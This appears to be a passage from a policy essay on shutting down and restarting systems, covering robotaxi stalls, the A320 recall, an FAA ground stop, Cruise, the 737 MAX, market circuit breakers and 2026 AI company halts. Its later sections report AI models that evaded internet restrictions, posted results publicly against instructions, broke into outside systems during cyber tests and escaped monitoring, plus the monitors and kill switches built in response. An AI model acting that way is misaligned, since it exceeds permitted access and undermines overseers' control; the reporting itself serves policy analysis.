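The restart needs the same care as the halt. NERC found no serious problem when the data centres reconnected in 2024, but warned that a large load returning in an uncontrolled way could cause one. A shutdown order that ends everywhere at midnight would risk such a return if providers were eager to resume work.

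### When off is not the safe state

A scheduler can safely be switched off as long as staff can plan by hand, but cutting power to a moving machine or stopping it on the spot can be the most dangerous thing to do.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to about 30% of the city and put out hundreds of traffic lights. Cars run by Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). But Waymo said the scale of the disruption overwhelmed parts of its system. More than 1,500 of its cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. At least three got in the way of emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

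Waymo suspended its service a little after 7 p.m. and returned the fleet to the roads on Sunday afternoon, Mission Local (2025) reported. The suspension kept more passengers from setting off, but it couldn't by itself clear the cars already blocking the road. People had to retrieve at least 63 of them by hand. That was about 4% of the cars that stalled, so most of the others probably got moving again without anyone at the wheel.

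No order caused the stalls, which began before the company's own pause. But a regulator who ordered every robotaxi to stop at once would cause similar stalls, even with the traffic lights working. A safer order would tell the operator to take no new passengers, have each car finish its current trip or pull over out of traffic, and then send it to a depot. The system would need to keep driving for about half an hour after the order took effect, so a ban on all use from a given minute would make this safer shutdown illegal.

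If the fault is in the driving itself, letting the cars drive for another half hour may be too dangerous, and crews have to move them instead. Twenty crews that each need an hour per car could clear 63 cars in a little over three hours, but would need 75 hours for 1,500. A procedure that works well for one broken-down car can therefore fail completely when many cars stop at once, for the same reason that three plants can't all borrow each other's planners.

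The same issue comes up in factories when an AI system controls a process directly instead of planning it. A furnace full of molten glass or a cold store full of vaccines needs control until it is empty. Operators have to empty it or hand it to another controller before they switch the AI off, so they cannot safely meet a deadline shorter than the time this takes.

### An orderly halt: the Airbus A320 in 2025

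Aviation regulators are used to halting machines across many countries. An episode in November 2025, which involved ordinary flight software and no AI, is probably the best example of doing it well.

On 30 October 2025 an A320 on JetBlue flight 1230 pitched downward without a command from its pilots. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls need. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, traced the weakness to a software update in one of the onboard computers. On Friday 28 November Airbus (2025) asked airlines to act immediately, and EASA made the action mandatory with an emergency directive the same day.

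The directive required airlines to replace or modify the computer before an aircraft's next flight, effective 23:59 UTC on Saturday 29 November, as FLYER (2025) reported. The US regulator set a matching deadline of 12:01 a.m. on Sunday, according to Clyde & Co's *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025). The deadlines fell on Thanksgiving weekend, one of the busiest of the year for American airlines. Around 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected.

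Airbus announced that by Monday 1 December, fewer than 100 of the 6,000 recalled A320 jets still needed the work, so more than 98% were ready about a day after the deadline. Passengers did suffer delays, but Dawn's *Airbus says most of its recalled 6,000 A320 jets now modified* (2025) reports that airlines were returning towards normal on Monday and that the changes were going faster than expected.

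The repairs were fast mainly because most aircraft needed only a rollback. According to ch-aviation (2025), this essentially reversed the recent update, took a few hours at most and could be done between flights. Some older aircraft needed new hardware, which is slower because someone has to supply the part.

Whether to stop together or in turn also matters much less when repairs are short. If the scheduler in the three-plant example took four hours to repair instead of five days, stopping together would lose 10 units, and stopping in turn would leave half a plant-day of exposure. The airlines could repair their fleets in whatever order suited their timetables and still finish within a weekend.

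The order was also narrow. It applied only to A320s with the faulty computer, so the others kept flying. It set a condition for ending the stop on each aircraft, which could return to service as soon as a mechanic had finished the work, without waiting for the rest of the fleet or a new decision by EASA. Anthropic had no such condition to meet when it received the US government's letter about Fable 5. In 2026, EASA replaced the emergency directive with one that clarifies the requirements and allows other ways of meeting them, so acting quickly didn't prevent it from improving the rules later.

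An AI provider can copy some of this. If a new version of a model has a fault and customers can go back to the previous month's version, a halt may last only hours. But the earlier version can have its own weaknesses, including those the update fixed, and if the fault has been in the model from the start, no earlier version is free of it.

### The backlog after a halt

A year later, flights in the United States stopped for just over four hours in response to a failure of communications equipment. Air travel took about two days to recover.

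On the afternoon of 13 November 2026, a contractor was replacing old copper connections at a remote site in Arkansas. Excess data flooded the network and disturbed radio and radar at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all departures at 3:54 p.m. Eastern time and allowed them again at 8:15 p.m. Aircraft already in the air went on to land. Stopping only departures was a well-chosen safe state, because planes can't wait in the air as they can on the ground.

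When one centre has a problem, the FAA normally shifts its work to a nearby one. In WFTV's *DOT's Duffy said ground stop might have been shorter*, former accident investigator Jeff Guzzetti said this was impossible here because both the primary and the backup systems had failed across the network. If all three plants stopped at once, they too would have no neighbour able to help.

Some people suspected that an AI tool called SMART, which the FAA had begun rolling out that week, had caused the nationwide ground stop. Jalopnik's *FAA's Nationwide Ground Stop Definitely Not Because Of New AI* reported that the homeland security secretary did not rule it out on the first afternoon. But the tool only suggests routes to human controllers, its maker denied any connection, and the head of the FAA later called the speculation unfounded, according to Cyprus Mail's *Root cause of US aviation shutdown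 not yet determined, Duffy says* (2026).

Senator Mark Warner proposed a more indirect link, suggesting that several outages that month came from organisations rushing to repair software flaws that AI had found (Singh, *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*). Officials haven't adopted this explanation for the ground stop. Airways' *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop* reports that on 2 December the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, blamed an error in setting up a router and poor network monitoring, while the contractor blamed an incompatibility between two types of router.

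Lifting the stop didn't restore the flight schedule. Chicago Crusader's *Flights resume after four-hour nationwide shutdown* (2026) explains that hundreds of diversions had left planes and crews in the wrong cities, and that federal limits on working hours kept many crews from flying late into the night. By Friday night, airlines had cancelled more than 2,000 of Saturday's flights. The FAA expected normal service by Sunday night, according to CBS News' *Flights expected to return to normal by Sunday night*.

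Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights on the Friday, some for other reasons, and the total for the episode passed 18,000. If the two counts are comparable, at least 30% of the cancelled flights were scheduled for later days, when the airspace was open again.

A backlog lasts so long because a system that normally runs close to full capacity has little to spare for catching up. After a five-day simultaneous stop, the three plants owe their customers 300 units. With the scheduler back, they can make 300 units a day, but new orders take 270, leaving only 30 a day for the backlog. Clearing it takes another ten days, so a five-day halt disrupts customers for 15. If each plant could make only 95 units a day, the spare capacity would be 15 a day and clearing the backlog would take 20 days.

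The calculation optimistically assumes that everything is in the right place when work resumes. After the ground stop, the airlines had to reposition planes and crews before they could use their capacity. The plants would have the same trouble if, during the halt, trucks had taken parts to the wrong region or staff had filled in orders on paper that the scheduler couldn't read.

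## Why operators and officials delay

A five-day halt that disrupts customers for 15 days costs an operator much more than five days' output. Once the operator has stopped, it bears most of that cost even if officials drop the order the next morning, so it has a reason to wait to see whether the order lasts. Officials also have a reason to wait, because an unnecessary order costs just as much as a necessary one.

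### One more day of running

An operator under a shutdown order can decide each morning whether to stop today or tomorrow. Running for another day earns it a profit of b. There is also a chance w that officials or a court will withdraw the order that day, which would spare the operator K, the one-off cost of stopping. K covers things like emptying machines, moving staff to the fallback and clearing the backlog. Against this, inspectors may catch the operator, with probability q, and fine it f. Another day also adds h to the compensation it can expect to owe if the system hurts someone. Delay pays if

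b + wK > qf + h.

In an invented example, b = $0.2 million, K = $3 million, w = 0.1, q = 0.3, f = $1 million and h = $0.1 million. Waiting a day is worth 0.2 + 0.3 = $0.5 million and costs 0.3 + 0.1 = $0.4 million, so the operator gains by delaying. If the operator is sure the order will stand (w = 0), waiting is worth only $0.2 million and it should stop. It should also stop if w stays at 0.1 but q rises to 0.5, because waiting then costs $0.6 million.

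In the first case nothing changes overnight, so the operator faces the same choice the next morning and delays again. If it carries on until officials either withdraw the order or catch it, it will pay the fine about 81% of the time. It still comes out about $270,000 ahead on average, because in about 27% of cases the order goes away and saves it $3 million. (Sometimes both happen on the same day.)

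Operators who expect an order to be reversed therefore have a reason to delay even when the fine is high. In this example, the fine must be about $1.3 million to make stopping worthwhile when w is 0.1, and about $5.3 million when w is 0.5.

Recent US orders give a rough idea of w. The federal ban on Claude lasted 27 days for civilian agencies before a court suspended it, and the controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. An operator that treated these as typical would estimate w at 4% to 6% a day, just below the 6.7% at which delay becomes worthwhile in the example. But w varies from day to day. On the morning a court is due to rule, it might be 50%, and almost any operator would wait for the ruling.

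The term h is usually much smaller than the harm, since an operator pays only for harm that victims can trace to it and claim compensation for. If the system does $2 million of harm a day on average and the operator expects to pay for a twentieth of it, h is $0.1 million. The operator in the example would gain $0.1 million from each day's delay, and other people would bear $1.9 million of uncompensated harm.

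The same inequality can also explain why an operator obeys quickly. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within five hours of the June letter. The letter threatened criminal penalties, and any customer could have seen that the model was still running.

### What the inequality leaves out

The profit b covers one day, but customers who leave during a halt may stay with a rival that kept running. An operator that expects this will estimate the cost of stopping at well above K. This concern is weaker if the order also stops its rivals.

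Companies also leave the decision to managers, whose interests differ from the company's. A manager who stops the system has to explain a guaranteed loss of $3 million, while one who waits will probably have nothing to explain that day and, if inspectors come, can point to the lawyers who expected the order to be overturned. The manager may therefore prefer to wait even when w is zero and stopping is better for the company.

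Finally, the inequality treats q as something inspectors control. In practice, the operator often holds the evidence they need.

### Cruise and the crash footage

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. The car's cameras recorded this, so Cruise had the best evidence.

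Cruise met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, the next day. According to the DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise didn't mention that the car had moved again. The DMV found out from another agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permit with immediate effect, on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

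Cruise disputed this. Its spokeswoman told Vice that the company had shown the DMV the full video several times on 3 October. She also announced that Cruise was pausing its driverless operations in San Francisco. The company could still run its cars with a safety driver on board.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise, which filed the firm's report with another state regulator (Cruise, 2024). More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meetings on 3 October. The firm concluded that Cruise played the full video, or tried to, and meant for officials to see what happened for themselves. But poor internet connections probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging. A forensic check couldn't establish which video the DMV saw.

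Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors but no regulators. Its clients included GM as well as Cruise, and its report doesn't cover GM's internal discussions (Smith, 2024). The firm found no intentional deception, according to SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident* (2024). However, Cruise later admitted to giving federal road-safety officials a false record with intent to influence their investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office. That record didn't go to the DMV, so the admission doesn't settle what happened at the DMV meeting.

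Whatever the motive, the incomplete disclosure may have given Cruise about ten extra days on the road. The DMV suspended the permit 11 days after it received the full footage. If it had received the footage on 3 October and taken just as long, it would have suspended the permit around 14 October.

Cruise lost more than it gained from those days. The fine was small for a company of its size, but the DMV had made the missing information a separate ground for suspension. A safety recall, large job cuts and a change of senior management followed. Welch (2024), in *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*, reports that GM blamed poor leadership and that Cruise's executives had taken an adversarial approach to regulators. An operator deciding whether to withhold evidence should therefore include the loss of its permit in f, along with any fine.

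### The Boeing 737 MAX

Officials can also delay a stop they have the power to order. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner with no AI in its flight controls, are a well-documented comparison.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushes the aircraft's nose down. The FAA issued a directive on 7 November reminding pilots how to respond, and completed a risk analysis on 3 December, according to FlightGlobal.

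The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* says that, even with the reminder, the FAA's analysts expected more than 15 fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix MCAS. They assumed the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft. The committee gives the fleet's lifetime as 30 years, while the International Business Times gives the aircraft's lifespan as 45. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying.

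The committee calls this gambling with the public's safety, and translates the estimate of 15 fatal crashes over 30 years into one every two years. But that rate assumes a fleet of 4,800, and only 387 aircraft were in service by March 2019. Fifteen crashes over 4,800 × 30 = 144,000 aircraft-years is one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. About 400 aircraft flying for the eight months until the fix would fly about 267 aircraft-years, with a roughly 3% chance of a fatal crash. This calculation is crude, because a fleet that takes years to reach full size would fly fewer than 144,000 aircraft-years, which would make the rate per aircraft higher. Still, the risk the FAA thought it was accepting was far smaller than "15 crashes" suggests.

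The analysis's weakest assumption was that only 1 pilot in 100 would fail to react properly when MCAS went wrong. If the figure had been 10 in 100, the chance of a crash before the fix would have been about one in four. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". In its guidance, the FAA expects pilots to react within four seconds. The committee found no sign that Boeing had shared the test with the FAA or airlines. One slow response can't establish a failure rate, but it was a good reason to doubt the 1 in 100 figure.

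Information also failed to circulate inside the FAA. Ali Bahrami, its head of safety, told the committee that he wasn't familiar with the details of the risk analysis. In February 2019 he had described the crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off". The FAA would not tell the committee which of its senior leaders had known about the estimate, so it is unclear whether any of them consciously accepted the risk.

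On 10 March 2019 a 737 MAX flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed, bringing the deaths in the two accidents to 346. By the same crude arithmetic, the FAA's estimate implied about a 1% chance of a crash in those 14 weeks.

By 12 March, authorities in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Singapore and several other countries, and airlines in countries including Brazil, India and South Korea, had grounded the aircraft. The FAA had issued a notice on 11 March that let the aircraft keep flying. On the evening of 12 March it announced that its review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft", and added that no other authority had given it data that would justify a grounding. The next morning Boeing showed officials evidence that the two flights had followed similar paths, and a part from the wreckage whose position was consistent with MCAS having been active. The FAA grounded the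 fleet at 3 p.m. that day.

The authorities that moved first seem to have acted mainly because the two crashes looked alike. In effect, they wanted evidence that the aircraft was safe before letting it fly, while the FAA wanted evidence of a danger before grounding it. No 737 MAX crashed during the FAA's three extra days. The harm came from the earlier delay, since a grounding in December would have prevented the second crash.

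### When waiting is reasonable

In March 2019, the FAA had a reason to wait before grounding the Boeing 737 MAX. Investigators did not yet have data from the Ethiopian Airlines aircraft's flight recorder, and two crashes of the same model can have different causes. Grounding a fleet also strands passengers and costs airlines money, with no safety benefit if the model has no fault.

A simple rule captures the choice. Let p be the chance that the fault is real, H the expected harm per day if it is, and C the daily cost of a stop. Stopping for a day is worthwhile if

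p·H > C.

Weak evidence of a fault can be enough to justify a shutdown when the possible harm is much greater than the cost of stopping. For example, if a possible fault in an AI system that dispatches ambulances would do $50 million of harm a day, and stopping the system costs $4 million a day, officials should stop it once they think the fault is more than 8% likely.

If officials follow this rule and stop systems when p is just above 8%, more than nine in ten of those stops will be false alarms. Officials would be right to order them but would still look foolish most of the time. Repeated false alarms also raise w, because operators learn that orders tend not to last. A doubtful order may therefore make later orders harder to enforce, even fully justified ones.

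Whether a delay is justified also depends on how soon better evidence will arrive. Waiting a day for a test result exposes people to one more day of risk, but the result may show that a halt is unnecessary. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA waited for a repair that was about eight months away while the aircraft kept carrying passengers. After the later Ethiopian crash, useful evidence reached the FAA within three days. By this standard the second wait was easier to defend, although it left the FAA out of step with other countries.

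Officials may also delay to protect their careers. Airlines and passengers notice a needless grounding at once, but nobody notices a needless risk if no accident follows. After a disaster, officials who waited have to explain themselves to a congressional committee, so the pressure to act is strongest just after the harm that an earlier stop would have prevented.

### Acting before the halt comes

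People who expect a halt may change their behaviour before it starts. Economists have studied this most closely in stock markets, where circuit breakers halt all trading after prices fall by a set amount, to give investors time to think. In the US, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it for another 15, and a 20% fall ends the day's trading, according to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*.

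Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a mathematical model in which this can backfire. An earlier version, by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), sets out the steps:

1. Two groups of investors disagree about how much a company will pay out. The optimists borrow money to buy more shares.
2. While the market is open, optimists can sell if bad news arrives. Once it closes, they can't, and might be unable to repay their loans. At the moment of closure they therefore give up all their borrowing, and the price has to fall to what the pessimists will pay.
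3. Optimists see this coming and start to sell before the price reaches the threshold.
4. Their selling lowers the price and makes it less stable, so the market becomes more likely to reach the threshold than it would have been without the rule.

Traders call the last step the magnet effect. The effect also makes thresholds hard to set, because price records from before the rule existed understate how often the breaker will trip. In the model, a breaker does have some benefit, since it makes very large gaps between a day's highest and lowest prices less likely.

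To test the model, the economists used trades in S&P 500 futures (contracts that closely follow the index) from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached a threshold, trading increased, further falls became more likely, and volatility rose at an increasing rate. This fits the model, but markets tend to be turbulent anyway when prices are falling, so the data can't fully separate fear of the halt from fear of whatever caused the fall.

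After a turbulent 2015, China's stock market regulator introduced a circuit breaker in January 2016 that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 4 January, the first day, prices reached both thresholds, the second only seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January they reached both again after just 14 minutes of actual trading, according to Macauley (2016), in *What just happened to China's stock markets?*. The regulator suspended the rule that day, its fourth in effect.

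The two thresholds were so close together that anyone still holding shares after the pause had good reason to sell quickly. Wang, Kim and colleagues found in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed prices from adjusting to new information. But the evidence for a magnet effect is mixed. Jian, Zhu and colleagues (2018) found in *The Magnet Effect of Circuit Breakers* that neither volatility nor the chance of a price fall rose in Chinese share-index futures when a halt was imminent, though they also looked for the effect in sudden price jumps.

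Researchers also disagree about the US, where the circuit breaker tripped four times in ten days in March 2020. Hui Chen told Vereckey that the market showed no obvious signs of malfunctioning as it approached the thresholds, so it would probably have been fine without the halts. Research published by the WFE, the trade body for stock exchanges, concluded that the halts helped, but the WFE has an interest in that conclusion because its members run circuit breakers.

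An AI shutdown could have a similar effect wherever people would lose something by being caught unprepared. If the hospital group in the earlier example hears at noon that its model will be shut down at midnight, staff may rush several days of discharge letters through it that afternoon and check each one less carefully. If the fault makes the model get doses wrong, the warning has increased the harm. The problem is worse with downloadable models, because people who expect officials to have the files taken down can copy them first. Maldonado expects companies to split work across several vendors, which is a slower and more useful way to prepare for a shutdown.

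A fixed threshold for stopping an AI system would also discourage companies from reporting failures. Everyone in a market can see a share price, but officials often learn about AI failures from the company responsible. If a rule required a shutdown after ten serious incidents, a company that had reported nine would have a strong reason not to report the tenth.

### Whether shutdown powers discourage disclosure

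The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing findings with CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, if their disclosures can lead to enforcement. It offers no evidence, but the reasoning is plausible.

Take a company that has found a flaw in its own model. If it tells officials, they will order a shutdown with probability s, at a cost to the company of L. If it keeps quiet, the flaw will come out anyway with probability r, and the company will then suffer the shutdown plus a penalty M for concealment. Leaving aside its conscience and reputation, it does better to disclose if

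s·L < r·(L + M).

With s = 0.3, r = 0.2 and L = $50 million, disclosure costs the company $15 million on average. Silence costs $10 million on average if there is no penalty for concealment, so the company keeps quiet. If the penalty, M, is $50 million, silence costs $20 million and the company discloses. A power to order shutdowns can therefore discourage disclosure, but it may not if concealment is risky enough.

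The evidence from aviation, cars and AI is mixed. Cruise's conduct seems to support the claim, since it told the DMV too little and the DMV could suspend its permit. But Quinn Emanuel found that the company's leaders were fixated on correcting press reports that their car had caused the accident. This fixation may explain the omission better than fear of a suspension does. Cruise's employees also pointed out that federal road-safety officials had received the full video within hours of their meeting.

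Boeing withheld its simulator result for years before anyone considered grounding the aircraft. The House Transportation Committee emphasises a different motive, avoiding costly simulator training for pilots. Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if its pilots couldn't switch freely between the old and new versions. Companies evidently hide safety findings for ordinary commercial reasons too, so removing the threat of a shutdown wouldn't make them fully open.

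Airbus is a counterexample, since it told airlines about the A320's fault at once even though regulators could ground the aircraft. Most of the repairs were quick, so L in the formula was small.

The Fable 5 order followed Amazon's disclosure of a flaw in Anthropic's product. As an investor in Anthropic and a reseller of its models, Amazon had something to lose, but less than Anthropic did. If the order discourages anyone from reporting flaws, it should mostly be companies that find them in their own models. Reports about competitors could increase, because a company may gain customers when officials stop a rival. Anthropic's promise to give quicker notice of jailbreaks is weak evidence of what companies will volunteer, because Anthropic made it while negotiating the return of its models.

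These cases are also a biased sample, because they exclude any company that successfully hid a flaw. A better test would compare how many findings AI companies sent to CAISI before and after June 2026, although a drop could also mean that their models had fewer flaws.

Penalties for concealing flaws may lead companies to test less, because the penalties apply only to companies that know about a flaw, and a company can avoid knowing by not running the test. Officials would find reduced testing harder to detect than a missing report.

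## When a company halts its own systems

A company that finds a flaw in its own model can halt the model without telling officials anything. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their work several times, and they have published more about those halts than the US government has about the Fable 5 order.

### What changes when managers give the order

The scope of a halt is simpler to set when a company halts its own systems. Managers can stop exactly the work that worries them, such as every research job in which a model can reach the internet, without fitting the halt to a law written for something else. They also know which computers run those jobs, so they have much less reason to stop other work as well.

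Managers should also have better information, since the company holds the records of what its models did, but only if somebody reads them. A letter from the congressional office of Rep. Casar criticises Anthropic over an April 2026 incident that went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic has since admitted that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". OpenAI had warnings weeks before its most serious incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

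The main drawback is that the people who decide when to restart also answer for the cost of the halt. Like any operator weighing a delay, the company bears only part of the harm, so even managers who are honest about the evidence will tend to halt too late and restart too early. The risk of bad publicity counters this tendency, because a second incident just after a restart would be very embarrassing.

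### OpenAI's halts

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods, which the company had made available to some of its staff. The model got around the limits on its internet access and posted results on a public website, despite instructions to post them only internally. OpenAI withdrew access, turned the failures it had seen into new tests, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. It then restored limited access.

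This halt is the OpenAI example most like a temporary shutdown order, because people were already using the system. OpenAI doesn't give the dates, but by 20 July the model had been back for several weeks. When OpenAI replayed some situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be minor. The safeguards also interrupted legitimate work, and the company has been adjusting them since.

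Withdrawing the model couldn't undo what it had already done. It had posted a faster way of training a small language model as an entry in a public contest. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it, including one from Anthropic's Opus 4.7. No harm came of this, but a leaked password would have spread just as easily.

The next halt came in July, after OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI first halted research jobs in which its frontier models could run code or use tools with access to the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then decided job by job what else could resume.

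OpenAI also stopped some training. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI's 18 August announcement described the two-week pause in the past tense, so outsiders apparently had no chance to observe it. The largest run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), while some smaller experiments were still on hold on 1 September.

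The September halt was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to a statement quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. (Inference means running a trained model.) The pause would last until OpenAI had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested its defences further by attacking them. OpenAI will not resume training the model from the affected run.

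OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not disclose this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, anyone relying on the company's earlier statement would have thought training was still halted.

OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Eleven days before 1 October is 20 September, the day of the incident. But *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the decision to halt development to 25 September. If that date is right, the wider pause lasted about six days, and OpenAI counted from the incident.

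Customers probably kept their tools throughout. The words "inference with tool-use" could cover customers' agents as well as OpenAI's own, but the company's statement on the restart, quoted by ANI, mentions only "internal inference".

### Anthropic's halts

Anthropic's summer halts came after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests run by outside organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. Both had resumed by 31 August, with stricter isolation and with monitoring that can end a test.

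The company also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. An environment is the set of tasks and software on which a model practises during reinforcement learning. By 31 August most of this training had resumed. Some high-risk environments were to stay off until staff could review them by hand, and others until a better version of the program that detects escape attempts was ready.

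According to the same document, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The move was part of a security drive that began in early April, so the July incidents did not cause it. During the drive, product teams stopped developing most new features, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its normal work. Most had done so by early summer.

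Anthropic also froze changes to its training environments for about a month that spring and found problems in more than 10% of them. Even a long and expensive halt can miss the part that fails next. Anthropic concedes that the security work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outsiders, where the July incidents came to light.

Another halt, in November, was not prompted by an incident. Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage that gives a model its basic abilities, from November to January at the earliest. He said the delay was meant to ensure higher safety standards, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). The company had also postponed full internal use of a frontier model and suspended public releases of new ones.

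| Halt | Use of existing models | Training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before 20 July | Staff lost access to the long-running model, then got limited access back | No halt reported |
| OpenAI, July to August | Research jobs that could run code or reach the internet | Two weeks for the latest models, longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI, September | Evaluation and internal use with tools | All training of the most capable models, until 1 October |
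| Anthropic, July to August | Outside cyber tests and, briefly, internal ones | Higher-risk environments, some still off on 31 August |
| Anthropic, November | Full internal use of a frontier model | Pretraining of the next model, until at least January |

None of these halts seems to have taken a working product away from customers, which probably made them much easier to order than a shutdown of ChatGPT or Claude would be. The halts mostly affected researchers and outside testers, and customers lost only models they had not yet received.

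### Side effects of the halts

Both companies stopped some safety work along with the risky work. The outside cyber tests that Anthropic paused assess how dangerous a model is before release, so the company had less independent evidence about its unreleased models during the pause. This does little harm if a company also delays the models' release, but it would matter a great deal if the company kept to its release date and skipped the tests.

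OpenAI had a similar problem in August, when many jobs involving Astra, its next major model, could not resume until staff had moved them to more secure computers. The company moved safety and alignment work first, which suggests that some of this work had stopped or was at risk of stopping, though OpenAI doesn't list which projects lost time.

Testing a repair may also require running the system. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, so it presumably exempted them from its own halt on tool use. A government that banned all use of a model could easily forget to include such an exemption and prevent the provider from showing that it had fixed the fault.

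The exercise had a small, unplanned benefit even for people who have never used an OpenAI product. The agents found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool built into a lot of web software. According to The Straits Times, Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they released a new version only after OpenAI reported it.

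OpenAI also delayed the release of Astra while it strengthened the model's safeguards, and told the US administration in advance, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The August halts can't explain the whole delay, because OpenAI had separately concluded that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

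OpenAI says that tighter security brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no total. Its new monitoring will continue after the halts, and the company estimates that this takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. Stopping for two weeks in every quarter would take up about 15% of the available time (14 days out of 91). The two percentages measure different things, but they suggest that the permanent safeguards could be a greater burden than the pauses that introduced them.

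The pauses also came close together. The September incident happened 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, and OpenAI told Condon's news agency that it expects to "hit pause" again. The company may have restarted too early in August, since its case for safety rested on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet. But closer monitoring also finds incidents that would once have gone unnoticed, so a second pause doesn't prove that the first one failed. To judge whether it did, outsiders would need to know how many escapes OpenAI missed before August, which OpenAI may not know either.

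The September incident exposed a more basic weakness. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI has since built a central off switch for its research systems, and OpenAI's *Control Room* says that it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That fixes the mechanical part of the delay, but a faster switch won't save much time if staff spent most of the two and a half hours deciding.

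The switch also stops the models if the switch itself fails. Stopping is a sensible safe state for research, where a false alarm wastes some computing time. A hospital that relied on the model would need a fallback before anyone connected the model to such a switch.

### Pausing while rivals carry on

A company that pauses alone may fall behind. Anthropic dates its first Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for developing more capable models, to September 2023. The company had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities exceeded what it could handle safely. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful set the pace of development.

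The displacement argument applies to developers as well as users. If a careful company halts its systems for a year, customers and talent may well go to a rival with weaker safeguards. The argument is strongest for risks that depend on who has the most capable model.

The argument is much weaker for the incidents of 2026. When OpenAI stops agents that might break out of its research computers, a rival's agents don't become more likely to break out that week. Very little of the risk moves to the rival, so a pause removes nearly all of it while the pause lasts. A policy could therefore treat short halts for containment differently from long halts in the race for capability.

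Critics of the change feared that it would remove the one promise that could hold a company back when stopping was expensive. The news site Transformer titled its article on the new policy *The end of voluntary pauses*. Contrary to the title, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused voluntarily within months, but the critics' concern was that a company without a commitment to pause can choose not to.

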